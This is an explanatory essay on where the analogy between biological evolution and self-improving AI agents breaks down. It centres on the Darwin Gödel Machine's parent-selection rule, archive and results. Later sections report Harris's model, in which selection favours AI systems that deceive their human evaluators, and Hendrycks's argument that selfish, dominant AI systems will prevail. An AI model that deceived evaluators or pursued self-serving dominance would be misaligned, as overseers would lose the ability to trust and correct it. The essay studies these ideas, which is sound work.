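# Where the analogy between biological evolution and self-improving AI breaks down

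## Natural selection and agents that rewrite their own code

A self-improving agent is an AI system that edits the code, prompts or tools it runs on, and the edited version then makes the later edits. Most current ones are ordinary program code wrapped around a foundation model, the large pretrained model that does the reading, reasoning and writing. Some of these systems store their earlier versions, test each new one on a set of tasks, and choose which versions to edit next partly by test score. Their designers compare this procedure to biological evolution, and one system from 2025 is called the Darwin Gödel Machine. The comparison relies on a few biological concepts that have narrower meanings in biology than in everyday use.

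### How a trait spreads

Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace published the idea of natural selection in 1858, and Darwin developed it a year later in *On the Origin of Species*. In natural selection, heritable traits spread because their bearers leave more descendants, without anyone choosing them. Darwin explained it by comparison with artificial selection, in which breeders choose the dogs, pigeons or cattle that will reproduce. Any population, even one of slow-breeding elephants, would grow without limit if nothing held it back, but in the wild, hunger, predators, disease and a shortage of nesting sites leave only some of its members to breed.

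The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the theory of natural selection to three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry sets out. Individuals of a species differ from one another (variation). Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (heredity). Different variants leave different numbers of offspring (selection).

One of Darwin's own examples was a wolf with unusually long legs, which runs faster, catches more prey and leaves more cubs. Suppose that 100 wolves out of 1,000 have long legs and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each cub has one parent and inherits its legs. A short-legged wolf leaves on average 1 cub that survives to breed, a long-legged wolf 1.2. The next generation then contains 900 short-legged wolves and 120 long-legged ones, and the long-legged share has risen from 10% to 120/1,020, or 11.8%.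 Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, give the general rule:

$$p(t+1) = p(t)\,\frac{w}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of one type in the population, $w$ is that type's fitness and $\bar{w}$ is the population's average fitness. In the first generation of wolves, the average is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.02. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a long-legged share of 21.7% after five generations, 40.8% after ten, 81.0% after twenty and 96.3% after thirty. The share grows slowly at first, when few wolves have long legs, and slowly again at the end, when nearly all of them do and the average fitness is close to that of the long-legged wolves.

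Each of Lewontin's principles is needed for this result. If all the wolves had equally long legs, there would be no longer-legged type to spread. If the cubs of long-legged wolves were no more likely than other cubs to have long legs, the extra cubs would not change leg length in the next generation. And if both types left the same number of cubs, the 10% share of long-legged wolves would change only by chance. The principles do have exceptions, though. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has pointed out that when two types leave equally many offspring, one can still take over if it breeds twice as fast.

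An advantage of 20% is large, but field biologists have measured larger ones. They express the strength of selection as a coefficient $s$, the fraction by which the disfavored type's fitness falls short of the favored type's; for the short-legged wolves it is about 0.17. *Estimation of Selection Intensity Against Dark Color Forms of the Spittlebug* puts $s$ at only one to two percent against the dark forms of a small insect in a warming climate, and compares this with J. B. S. Haldane's estimate of 0.332 in favor of the dark form of the peppered moth. Selection on the moth later changed direction. *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (Cook, Grant and colleagues, 2012) recounts that dark moths became common during the industrial revolution, when soot blackened the bark on which the moths rest by day, and have declined rapidly since 1970 as the bark has grown cleaner. Estimates for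 26 British sites during the decline average 0.113 *against* the dark form. The usual explanation is that birds eat the moths they can see, and dark moths are easier to see on clean bark than on sooty bark.

### Fitness and lineages

For that reason biologists define fitness as expected reproductive success in a given environment. Defining it as the actual number of offspring invites an old objection, that "the fittest leave the most offspring" would then be true by definition and explain nothing. Most philosophers of biology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry, answer that fitness is a probabilistic disposition. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, a long-legged wolf that dies in a rockfall before breeding was as fit as its long-legged siblings.

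The disposition is harder to quantify, and Smith and colleagues show that biologists measure it in many ways. Absolute fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring, which is 1.2 for the long-legged wolves. Relative fitness compares types by the share of the next generation each is expected to contribute. A type can have the highest relative fitness in a population that is dying out, and relative fitness cannot be compared across populations.

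Two organisms with the same average number of offspring can also differ in how many descendants they leave. One that leaves two offspring every year has four descendants after two years, while one that alternates between one and three has only three. Chance matters most when a trait has just appeared. Haldane calculated that a new mutation with a small advantage $s$ has about a $2s$ chance of becoming established, so a mutation with a one percent advantage dies out about 98 times in 100.

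A variant is a new version of an organism that differs from its parent, and a lineage is a variant together with all its descendants. Smith and colleagues recommend distinguishing between organisms and lineages, because individual organisms are born and die, but what selection favors in the long run is easiest to describe in terms of what happens to lineages.

### Open-endedness

Evolution has kept producing new kinds of organisms for billions of years. Researchers call a process open-ended if it continues to produce things that are new and not merely random. Stock and Gorochowski (2024), in *Open-endedness in synthetic biology*, name natural evolution as a prime example and also count technology, science and art as open-ended.

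Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, turned the idea into a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be organisms, aircraft designs or programs. An observer watches the sequence and uses what it has seen to predict what will come. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error when it has seen the artifacts up to time $t$ and predicts the one at a later time $T$. The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable. Novelty means

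$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, and however far ahead it looks, some still later artifact will be harder for it to predict. Learnability means

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so that an observer who has seen more of the history predicts any given artifact better.

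A television showing static fails the novelty condition, because once a viewer has learned the statistics of the noise, it offers nothing new. If someone keeps switching the set to an arbitrary channel, each switch is a surprise, but it fails the learnability condition because past channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but incomprehensible, while a superintelligent alien would understand them all and find none of them new. Of the three observers they consider, only a student of aerospace engineering would find the designs both new and understandable, so the machine is open-ended only for the student. The observer need not be human, so the definition can cover biological evolution.

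Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness also covers systems with a fixed goal. They count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, as open-ended within its narrow domain, because professionals learn from its play but still lose to its later versions. Stock and Gorochowski note that some definitions require a process to have no clearly defined objective, which would exclude AlphaGo, since it plays to win, but include evolution. Open-endedness can also run out. AdA, an agent trained on billions of simulated tasks, stopped producing much novelty after about a month of training, and Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended.

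### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the ambition to build self-improving AI through I. J. Good's 1966 speculation about machines that design better machines to the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. A Gödel machine rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Nobody can supply such proofs for practical systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept the self-rewriting but replaced the proof with a test.

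Ren and colleagues divide an agent into its foundation model and a scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. An agent can improve by changing either one. Changing the scaffold is faster and easier to undo than retraining the model, but the gains are less lasting. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the scaffold.

The search begins with a single, deliberately simple coding agent. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them whole. Given a description of a software problem, it tries to solve the problem by editing the code. This agent is also the first entry in the archive, the store of agents from which each iteration picks parents.

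**Choosing a parent.** The program draws a parent from the archive at random, with odds that depend on two things: the agent's test score $\alpha$, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and the number $n$ of its existing children that can still edit code. Each agent's weight in the draw is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

A childless agent has a selection weight of 0.5 if it solves half its tasks and about 0.05 if it solves a fifth of them. The better agent's weight also drops to 0.05 once it has nine working children. High scorers are therefore more likely to be chosen as parents until they have produced many children, and low scorers always keep some chance of being chosen. Zhang and colleagues wrote this rule, and the agents cannot change it.

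**Diagnosis.** In outline, the parent reads the logs of its own test and proposes a change to itself, but in the runs that Zhang and colleagues report, a separate model did this. They chose OpenAI's o1 for its reasoning ability and gave it the parent's code, the log of a task the parent had failed, the parent's attempted solution, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. They asked o1 for one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, not tied to the particular bug, and phrased as a request that a software engineer could carry out. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent diagnose itself.

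The parent receives this request like any other programming problem, except that it must change its own code, and the edited code is the child.

Full benchmarks are expensive to run, so a child starts with a short test and moves on to longer ones only if it does well. Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks in separate runs. The first, SWE-bench Verified, consists of real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects, screened by people to make sure that each is solvable. The agent writes a fix, and hidden tests determine whether it works. A child was first tested on 10 tasks to check whether it could still edit code at all. If it could, it was tested on 50 more. It went on to 200 tasks only if it solved over 40% of the 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive. All 200 tasks came from three projects, most of them from the web framework Django. The second benchmark,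 Polyglot, has smaller exercises in six programming languages, and its stages were 10 and 50 tasks.

The program adds a child to the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, and discards it otherwise. The score does not affect entry, so a child that is worse than its parent can still become a parent. In the SWE-bench run, 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) met both conditions.

The agents could rewrite their tools, prompts and workflow, all written in Python. The foundation model, the parent-selection rule, the conditions for entering the archive, the benchmarks and the sandbox stayed fixed. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026), a secondary analysis of the published results, describes this as a division of labor in which people supply the seed and the boundaries and the AI supplies successive concrete designs. Zhang and colleagues left an editable selection rule to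 future work, along with agents that rewrite their own training scripts to train new foundation models.

### What the runs produced

The SWE-bench run lasted 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, and took about two weeks. The best agent's score on the subsets of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. After 80 iterations on Polyglot, the best agent's score on the 50-task subset rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Because 50 tasks is a small sample, Zhang and colleagues also tested the first and best agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%.

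Three comparison runs repeated the search with part of the method removed, to test which parts mattered. In the first, the original agent made every edit, so improvements to its descendants never improved the editing. The second had no archive, and each edit started from the latest agent that still worked. The third kept the archive but always chose the top scorer as the parent.

| Version of the search | SWE-bench Verified (subsets) | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
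|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Without self-improvement | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Without the archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Removing the archive reduced the gains the most. Without it, the search gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot, because one bad edit gave every later edit a worse starting point. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where better agents make better edits, accounts for a smaller part of the gains. When the original agent did all the editing, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, although most of that gain came early.

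The smaller gaps deserve some caution. Each Polyglot task is worth 2 percentage points, as Li and colleagues point out, so the difference between 38.0% and 28.0% is five tasks. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a lucky run of the full method is unlikely to explain the difference. The comparison runs were not repeated.

The edits look like the work of a competent programmer. The first agent could only view and replace whole files, while later ones could view a range of lines and replace a single passage. Others summarized the conversation when it grew too long for the model, or wrote several candidate solutions and had a model pick the best. The same idea could succeed or fail depending on how it was implemented. Li and colleagues cite two agents that both tried to make editing more precise. One scored 23.3% and the other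 40.5%. The best agent's ancestors included some, at iterations 4 and 56, that did worse than their own parents.

The agents used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit their code and take the SWE-bench tests, and o3-mini, from early 2025, for the Polyglot tests. When Zhang and colleagues checked in April 2025, the best open-source agent with results reproduced by the benchmark's maintainers was designed by people and scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard of 1 September 2026 has Claude Opus 5 in first place with 97.00% on all 500 tasks, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because it is saturated. Vals AI gives its agents only a command line, which is fewer tools than the Darwin Gödel Machine started with. A better foundation model in a minimal scaffold has therefore scored far higher than the older model did after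 80 rounds of scaffold editing.

### The comparison its designers make

Zhang and colleagues compare their method to evolution in several places, more strongly in some than in others. The method relies on testing instead of proofs, and they write that this mirrors biological evolution, where mutations are "not verified in advance but are produced, trialed, and then selected via natural selection." They also explain the name of the system by saying that its "principles echo Darwinian evolution," because new agents arise when the search selects an earlier agent from the archive, modifies it and keeps the result if it is interestingly new.

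An appendix describes the project as "heavily inspired by the mechanisms of Darwinian evolution" and lists variation, selection and the preservation of lineages as those mechanisms. Code edits correspond to mutations, and benchmark tests correspond to selection. The archive, which lets many lineages continue side by side, corresponds to the genetic diversity that a population preserves.

Zhang and colleagues cite Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness and ask how AI research might emulate an evolutionary process that tends toward "an ever greater capacity to evolve." They present their system as a step toward AI that "not only learns but evolves." They also use science as a model, often in the same passage, since discoveries there build on earlier ones and speed up later ones. They acknowledge that the present system improves toward one objective, a score on coding tasks, and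 suggest that a later version could let the tasks change along with the agents, "as in true open-ended processes."

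## What people infer from evolution, and when a difference undoes the inference

Designers can borrow ideas from evolution without claiming anything about what their systems will do. The comparison becomes an argument when someone offers a fact about evolution as a reason to expect something of AI. People repeatedly draw five conclusions this way: that engineered search can produce intelligence, that agents can improve beyond their benchmarks, that a search with no stated objective has a hidden one, that self-improvement will proceed at a certain pace, and that AI will become self-serving. A difference between evolution and AI can invalidate one of these arguments without affecting another.

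### How an argument from analogy works

Someone who argues from analogy observes that two things are alike in some respects and that one has a further feature, then concludes that the other plausibly has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons.

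John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities between two things the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the first thing that the second may or may not share, and the conclusion is always about one of these features. For evolution and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the positive analogy includes variation and inheritance. The negative analogy includes the parent-selection rule, which Zhang and colleagues wrote for the machine but nobody wrote for nature. The neutral analogy includes whether the agents would keep producing new things for as long as life has.

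Counting similarities and differences does not show whether an argument from analogy is good. Peter Achinstein noted that swans of the same color flock together, but this is no reason to expect congruent line segments to cluster, even though "has the same color as" and "is congruent with" have the same logical properties. Mary Hesse proposed a stricter condition, that the two things must not differ in anything essential, but what counts as essential depends on the conclusion. Paul Bartha therefore starts with how the known features in the familiar case are connected to the feature being inferred. He then asks whether the unfamiliar case is known to lack anything that this connection relies on.

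That gives a test for all five inferences: a difference undoes an inference only if the conclusion depends on the feature that differs.

British courts have applied much the same test to everyday accidents. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could foresee that carelessness would cause harm, and the consumer had no chance to inspect the drink. A court later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair made an elevator collapse. None of the differences between an elevator and a bottle of ginger beer affected the liability. A crane is much more like an elevator than ginger beer is, but the principle did not apply when a defective crane injured a workman, because he could have examined the crane and already knew about the defects.

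When an inference fails this test, its conclusion may still be true. It just needs support from somewhere else.

### Possibility

1. Natural selection produced human intelligence, and nobody guided it.
2. Engineers can run a search that has whatever natural selection needed to do this.
3. Therefore, engineered search can produce intelligence at the human level.

*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) stresses that evolution produced the brain with no designer, no objective function and no training pipeline. It also draws on Richard Dawkins and Daniel Dennett for the view that Darwinian selection can operate in any medium that supports variation, selection and retention, including a computer.

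Evolution has no designer, which is an obvious difference from a self-improving agent, but this does not weaken the inference. If a process without foresight could produce intelligence, adding foresight should not make the task harder. The second premise is easier to challenge. Evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, and its success on Earth may be weak evidence of how likely intelligence was to evolve, since only intelligent beings could ask the question.

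*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues that automated search will not do most of the design of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can learn and reason across as wide a range of subjects as a person can. The essay accepts that people may build AGI and that automated search may help to tune it. Such search suits programs that take little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms take a lot of computation to run and rest on fairly simple principles, so people design them. Similarly, the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but designed their aircraft themselves. If this is right, engineers are less likely to reach human-level AI by an evolution-like search, but the argument doesn't settle whether they *could*, which is all that the possibility inference concludes.

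### Escape and the hidden objective

The next two inferences both turn on whether evolution has an objective. One says that agents can escape the limits of their benchmark:

1. Evolution has kept innovating without an objective.
2. An open-ended search over AI agents can do without an objective in the same way.
3. Therefore, agents in such a search can outgrow the benchmark they started with.

The other says that no search is as free as it looks:

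1. Evolution looks aimless, but it always favors variants that leave more descendants, so it has an objective after all.
2. Every search has some rule that favors certain variants over others.
3. Therefore, a search described as having no objective has one too.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that evolution has no objective and is not searching for a final organism. If reproduction were the goal, most of what looks like progress in the history of life would be a step backward, because large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly and less efficiently than single cells do. Lehman and Stanley think innovation comes more from organisms finding new niches, or ways of life, than from any improvement in reproduction.

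They also argue that pursuing an ambitious objective tends to make it harder to reach, because the steps that lead to a result often look nothing like it. Humans descend from flatworms, and a breeder who wanted humans would have had no reason to favor those flatworms. Some of their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where users evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like and building on one another's work. Users found pictures of faces, cars and butterflies, mostly by building on pictures that resembled something else. When they set out to evolve a particular kind of picture, they often failed. Woolley and Stanley then gave the same algorithm some of the finished pictures as targets, and it could not effectively produce them again.

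*Abandoning Objectives*, a second 2011 paper by Lehman and Stanley, describes a search algorithm built on this idea and tests it on simulated robots in a maze. The maze has dead ends that come close to the goal. A search that selects the robots finishing nearest to the goal tends to get stuck in them. Novelty search ignores the goal and selects robots whose behavior differs most from what came before. The novelty of a robot $x$ is

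$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ most similar behaviors among the current robots and an archive of earlier novel ones. The formula is just the average distance to those neighbors. Novelty search produced robots that reached the goal after significantly fewer evaluations than the search that was aiming for it. Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, later extended the argument to the funding of science and the education of children.

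Lehman and Stanley conclude from these results that evolutionary algorithms could reach much further without a fixed objective. The escape inference applies this conclusion to self-improving agents, and its second premise is the most open to dispute. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a higher benchmark score improves an agent's odds of becoming a parent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a later system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, whose designers observed that existing self-improving agents are built on the assumption that a fixed test stays valid as the agents improve. Their system changes the evaluators along with the agents. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) objects more broadly that living things sustain their own evolution without scientists continually redesigning them, while present AI systems,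 including the Darwin Gödel Machine, improve toward objectives that people supply.

The contrary reading of evolution is also common. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, for example, treats natural selection as an algorithm that edits the genome, and through it the brain, in ways that tend to increase reproductive fitness. *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022) comes close to the hidden-objective conclusion, although its subject is human creativity. Stanley and Lehman had used Elvis Presley and his band as an example of discovery without an objective. The paper argues that the musicians did have an objective, to record a good song, but that it was much vaguer than the objectives people give to computers.

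Novelty search provides some support for this reading. Lehman and Stanley write that it "explicitly maximizes novelty," and the experimenter has to choose a measure of distance to suit the task. If that measure compares only where robots finish, a new route to a familiar spot doesn't count as novel. The first premise is the vulnerable one here, because it goes from what selection favors to a claim about evolution's objective. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether selection maximizes anything at all.

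The escape inference holds only if evolution had no objective, and the hidden-objective inference holds only if it had one, so nobody can rely on both unless "objective" means something different in each. Lehman and Stanley grant that evolution optimizes reproduction, but call this "largely orthogonal" to what makes its discoveries interesting. They distinguish a target, which is a particular result chosen in advance (such as a picture of a car), from a criterion that applies at every step (such as leaving more descendants). A great many different organisms meet that criterion.

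If evolution has a criterion but no target, we can conclude from the hidden-objective inference only that every search has a criterion, which doesn't help much in predicting what the search will find. The escape inference is also somewhat weaker. A benchmark score, too, is a criterion applied at every step, so anyone who expects agents to outgrow it has to explain why scoring well leaves as much room for variety as reproducing does.

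*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) takes a middle position, in which adaptation depends on both improving fitness and exploring for novelty. It notes that in some open-ended algorithms, survival is a pass-or-fail threshold, and variants get no extra credit for passing easily. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses both a threshold and a score. Any agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, but the choice of parents depends on the score.

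### Pace

1. Evolution took billions of years to produce humans, whose abilities then grew enormously in a tiny fraction of that time.
2. Whatever set this pace also operates in AI.
3. Therefore, AI will make a similarly sudden leap.

People who worry about AI safety call the expected leap the sharp left turn. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* disputes the second premise, the one most open to challenge, by examining what caused the human leap. Other animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and only their genes carry information forward. Human culture passes on some of what people learn. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. The essay's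 figures are rough, but its argument holds as long as the gap is very large.

Developers do not run billions of steps of learning and then discard nearly all the results before each small change to an AI's design. AI has no comparable loss of learning to fix, so on this account the human leap is no evidence that AI will make one. The essay still considers a fast takeoff possible, for example if AI systems speed up AI research, but that would be a different mechanism, and the argument for it would have to rest on facts about AI.

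Evolution's pace can also serve as a baseline. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) credits Farmer and Belin with predicting in 1991 that artificial organisms would evolve far faster than biological ones. They based this prediction on two differences from biology. Artificial organisms would pass acquired traits directly to their descendants, and innovation would come from design, not random variation.

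Lo and Zhao turn the prediction into a model. Individuals choose between two actions, and the environment determines which one succeeds in each generation. Let $p$ be the probability that the first action succeeds and $f$ the share of a lineage that chooses it. The lineage grows fastest in the long run when $f=p$, and otherwise it loses

$$p\log\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

in expected logarithmic growth per generation. If the first action succeeds 80% of the time and only half the lineage chooses it, the loss is about 0.19. The model compares how quickly three kinds of population get rid of this loss after the environment changes. In a Darwinian population, behavior is fixed at birth, so adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behavior starts out rare. In a Lamarckian population, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. Agent-directed individuals also generate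 several variants of themselves and keep the best. When learning is effective enough, the agent-directed population adapts fastest and the Darwinian one slowest.

We can't use the ranking to predict how many months or years anything will take, because that depends on how well the agents learn and how hard the problem is. Even in the most favorable case, the gain from generating $n$ variants grows roughly as $2\log n$, so going from 1,000 variants to 2,000 adds no more than going from 10 to 20. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate pace from AI's own record by multiplying recent yearly gains in hardware (1.5 times), investment (2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency (3 times). Together these give about a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power. They leave open how far that increase translates into ability and how much AI-led research will add.

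### Drives

1. Natural selection made organisms self-serving, because those that secured food, safety and mates left more descendants.
2. Selection among AI systems will also reward self-serving behavior.
3. Therefore, AI systems will become self-serving.

Dan Hendrycks made an argument of this kind in 2023. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) examines the concern using a model in which AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive. Harris uses "fitness" to mean this share of computing power, which people set, rather than reproductive success in the wild.

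Unlike in biology, the model's variants are designed rather than produced by random mutation, and a child may have almost nothing in common with its parent. Harris still finds that selection can favor a harmful trait. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's fitness beyond what its real ability contributes, selection favors both ability and deception. For example, a system that gets 5 units of computing power for its ability and 2 for deceiving its evaluators will have more descendants than a more able system that gets 6 for ability and none for deception.

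The drives inference therefore depends on what earns a system descendants, not on random mutation, so the second premise is the vulnerable one. In Harris's model, people control what earns descendants, although they cannot control which successors a system proposes. Harris suggests basing the reward on objective performance at well-defined tasks, which would be harder to achieve by deception than a human judge's approval. That would tie the agents more closely to a fixed benchmark, which, according to the escape inference, they will outgrow.

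## Who decides which variants reproduce

In Harris's model, people act as breeders. They don't design each new AI system, but they decide how many descendants it gets. Nobody has this control over the reproduction of wild wolves. The contrast between evolution and the search that produces self-improving agents is not always this sharp, though, because biology has many cases of partial control, and some AI systems leave more of the decision to the agents than others do.

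### Wolves, cats and pigeons

Boudry and Friederich write in *The Selfish Machine?* that biologists most often judge whether a population is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. The number of descendants a wild wolf leaves depends on its running ability, its prey, its luck and the other wolves. For some domesticated animals, owners arrange every mating. House cats fall in between. People feed and shelter them, but the overwhelming majority choose their own mates, so biologists often call their domestication incomplete. Domesticated animals can also escape and breed on their own again, becoming feral. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that this happens even though domestication can leave animals less able to thrive in nature.

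*The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”* (Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández, 2026) traces the term "artificial selection" to the sheep breeders of Moravia, now in the Czech Republic, where Christian Carl André proposed it in 1812, before Darwin was writing. Darwin divided the practice into two kinds. In methodical selection, a breeder picks parents to reach a planned result. In unconscious selection, the breeder keeps animals for some trait without planning to change the breed, and other traits spread with it. If a shepherd always breeds from the ewes with the thickest wool, and those ewes also happen to be calm, the flock will grow calmer over the generations without the shepherd intending it.

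Unconscious selection may have shaped domestic breeds more than methodical selection did. Because it has no goal, it links methodical selection to natural selection. Alvarez Tostado Reyes and colleagues read Darwin as treating all selection as one continuum. Wallace disagreed and thought that evidence from domestic animals did not belong in an argument about how new species arise.

Some computer programs belong near the wild end. Tierra is a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time over many generations. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* lists what such worlds have produced, including parasites, parasites of parasites, deception and arms races. People built Tierra and can switch it off, but they don't decide which of its programs reproduce.

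Selection in the Darwin Gödel Machine is much closer to pigeon breeding than to natural selection. Its designers wrote a partly random rule for choosing parents, and a program used that rule to pick each one.

### The rule for choosing parents

The program favors agents with high scores and few children. With $\alpha_i$ for the test score of agent $i$ and $n_i$ for the number of its children that can still edit code, the full rule of Zhang and colleagues is

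$$s_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(\alpha_i-\alpha_0)}},\qquad h_i=\frac{1}{1+n_i},\qquad p_i=\frac{s_i h_i}{\sum_j s_j h_j}$$

The score term $s_i$ follows an S-shaped curve, and Zhang and colleagues set its midpoint $\alpha_0$ to 0.5 and its steepness $\lambda$ to 10. The program draws an agent as the next parent with probability $p_i$, which is the agent's weight, $s_i h_i$, divided by the sum of all the weights. It never draws an agent with a perfect score.

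Suppose an archive holds three agents, A, B and C, which solve 50%, 40% and 20% of their tasks. The table shows each agent's chance of becoming the next parent in three situations. The middle column excludes A's children from the draw to isolate how having children affects A's own chance.

| Agent | No children yet | A has four children | No children yet, but $\lambda=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (50%) | 61.2% | 24.0% | 80.4% |
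| B (40%) | 32.9% | 64.6% | 19.2% |
| C (20%) | 5.8% | 11.4% | 0.4% |

Doubling the steepness would cut C's chance from about 1 in 17 to 1 in 250. A weak agent's chance of reproducing therefore depends on a number that people chose.

In biology, an organism expected to have many surviving offspring is fit by definition. Under this selection rule, each working child lowers its parent's chance of being selected again. Zhang and colleagues call $h_i$ a novelty bonus, although it measures how little the search has used an agent rather than how unusual the agent is. A successful lineage can still spread, because the children can be selected too. If A's four children also solve half their tasks, there is an 87% chance that the next parent will be A or one of its children.

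The formula is one of many decisions that Zhang and colleagues made for the search:

| Decision | What they chose |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | One simple coding agent with two tools |
| Models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit code and take the SWE-bench tests, o3-mini to take the Polyglot tests, o1 to diagnose failures |
| Randomness of the models' answers | A temperature setting of 1.0 throughout |
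| Instructions for the diagnosis | One general improvement at a time, with no potentially endless loops and no forced use of a particular tool |
| Test tasks | Up to 200 from SWE-bench Verified, up to 60 from Polyglot |
| Entry to longer tests | A score above 40%, plus a place in the top two for the longest SWE-bench test |
| Entry to the archive | Code that runs and can still edit a codebase |
| Parents per draw | Two for SWE-bench, four for Polyglot |
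| Safety limits | A sandbox and a time limit on each execution |
| End of the run | After 80 new agents |

Within these limits, the models decided what to change and how. The final decision in the table, when to stop, has no equivalent in nature, since nobody ends evolution after a fixed number of births. Cost is one reason to stop a search. A single SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, and testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run.

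### Abandoned agents and extinct lineages

The archive keeps variants that a wild population would lose, so the search can return to them later. Under the rule for how a trait spreads, a type's share of the next generation is its present share multiplied by its relative fitness, so a share that falls to zero stays at zero, however well the type would have done later. If the pale peppered moths had died out while soot covered the trees, only a new mutation or moths from elsewhere could have brought them back once the bark was cleaner.

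The formula for choosing parents does not include an agent's current share of the population. An agent that has not been selected for 60 iterations keeps the weight it had when it entered the archive. Its probability of being selected falls as other agents join, but never reaches zero. A single draw revives it, and the program then works from an exact copy.

Nature has partial substitutes for the archive. Seeds, for example, can lie dormant in the soil for years and then reintroduce an old type, but they eventually die and preserve only a haphazard sample of earlier types. A closer substitute exists in the laboratory, where Richard Lenski's group freezes samples of its evolving bacteria and can restart evolution from any of them. The contrast with the archive is therefore sharp for wild populations but much weaker for populations that people keep.

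The archive also removes most of the struggle for existence. In the wild, new arrivals compete with residents for food and nesting sites. In the archive, adding an agent never displaced another, so every agent that entered stayed until the end of the run and competed only to become a parent.

Going back to weaker agents seems to have helped, since the search did worse when it always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

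### Hendrycks's argument and the reply from domestication

Samuel Butler predicted in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Dan Hendrycks made a more careful case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). As Boudry and Friederich reconstruct his argument, there will be many different AI systems, developers will copy some of their features and drop others, and some systems will do better than others in a competitive economy. Hendrycks concludes that natural selection will operate on AI, because these conditions satisfy Lewontin's three principles.

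Hendrycks also argues that natural selection typically produces selfish organisms. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or between individuals who return favors. Hendrycks doubts that these circumstances will hold between people and AI systems that surpass them in every respect, and so expects the most selfish and dominant systems to win. AI systems can also copy themselves far faster than organisms reproduce, which would leave people little time to respond.

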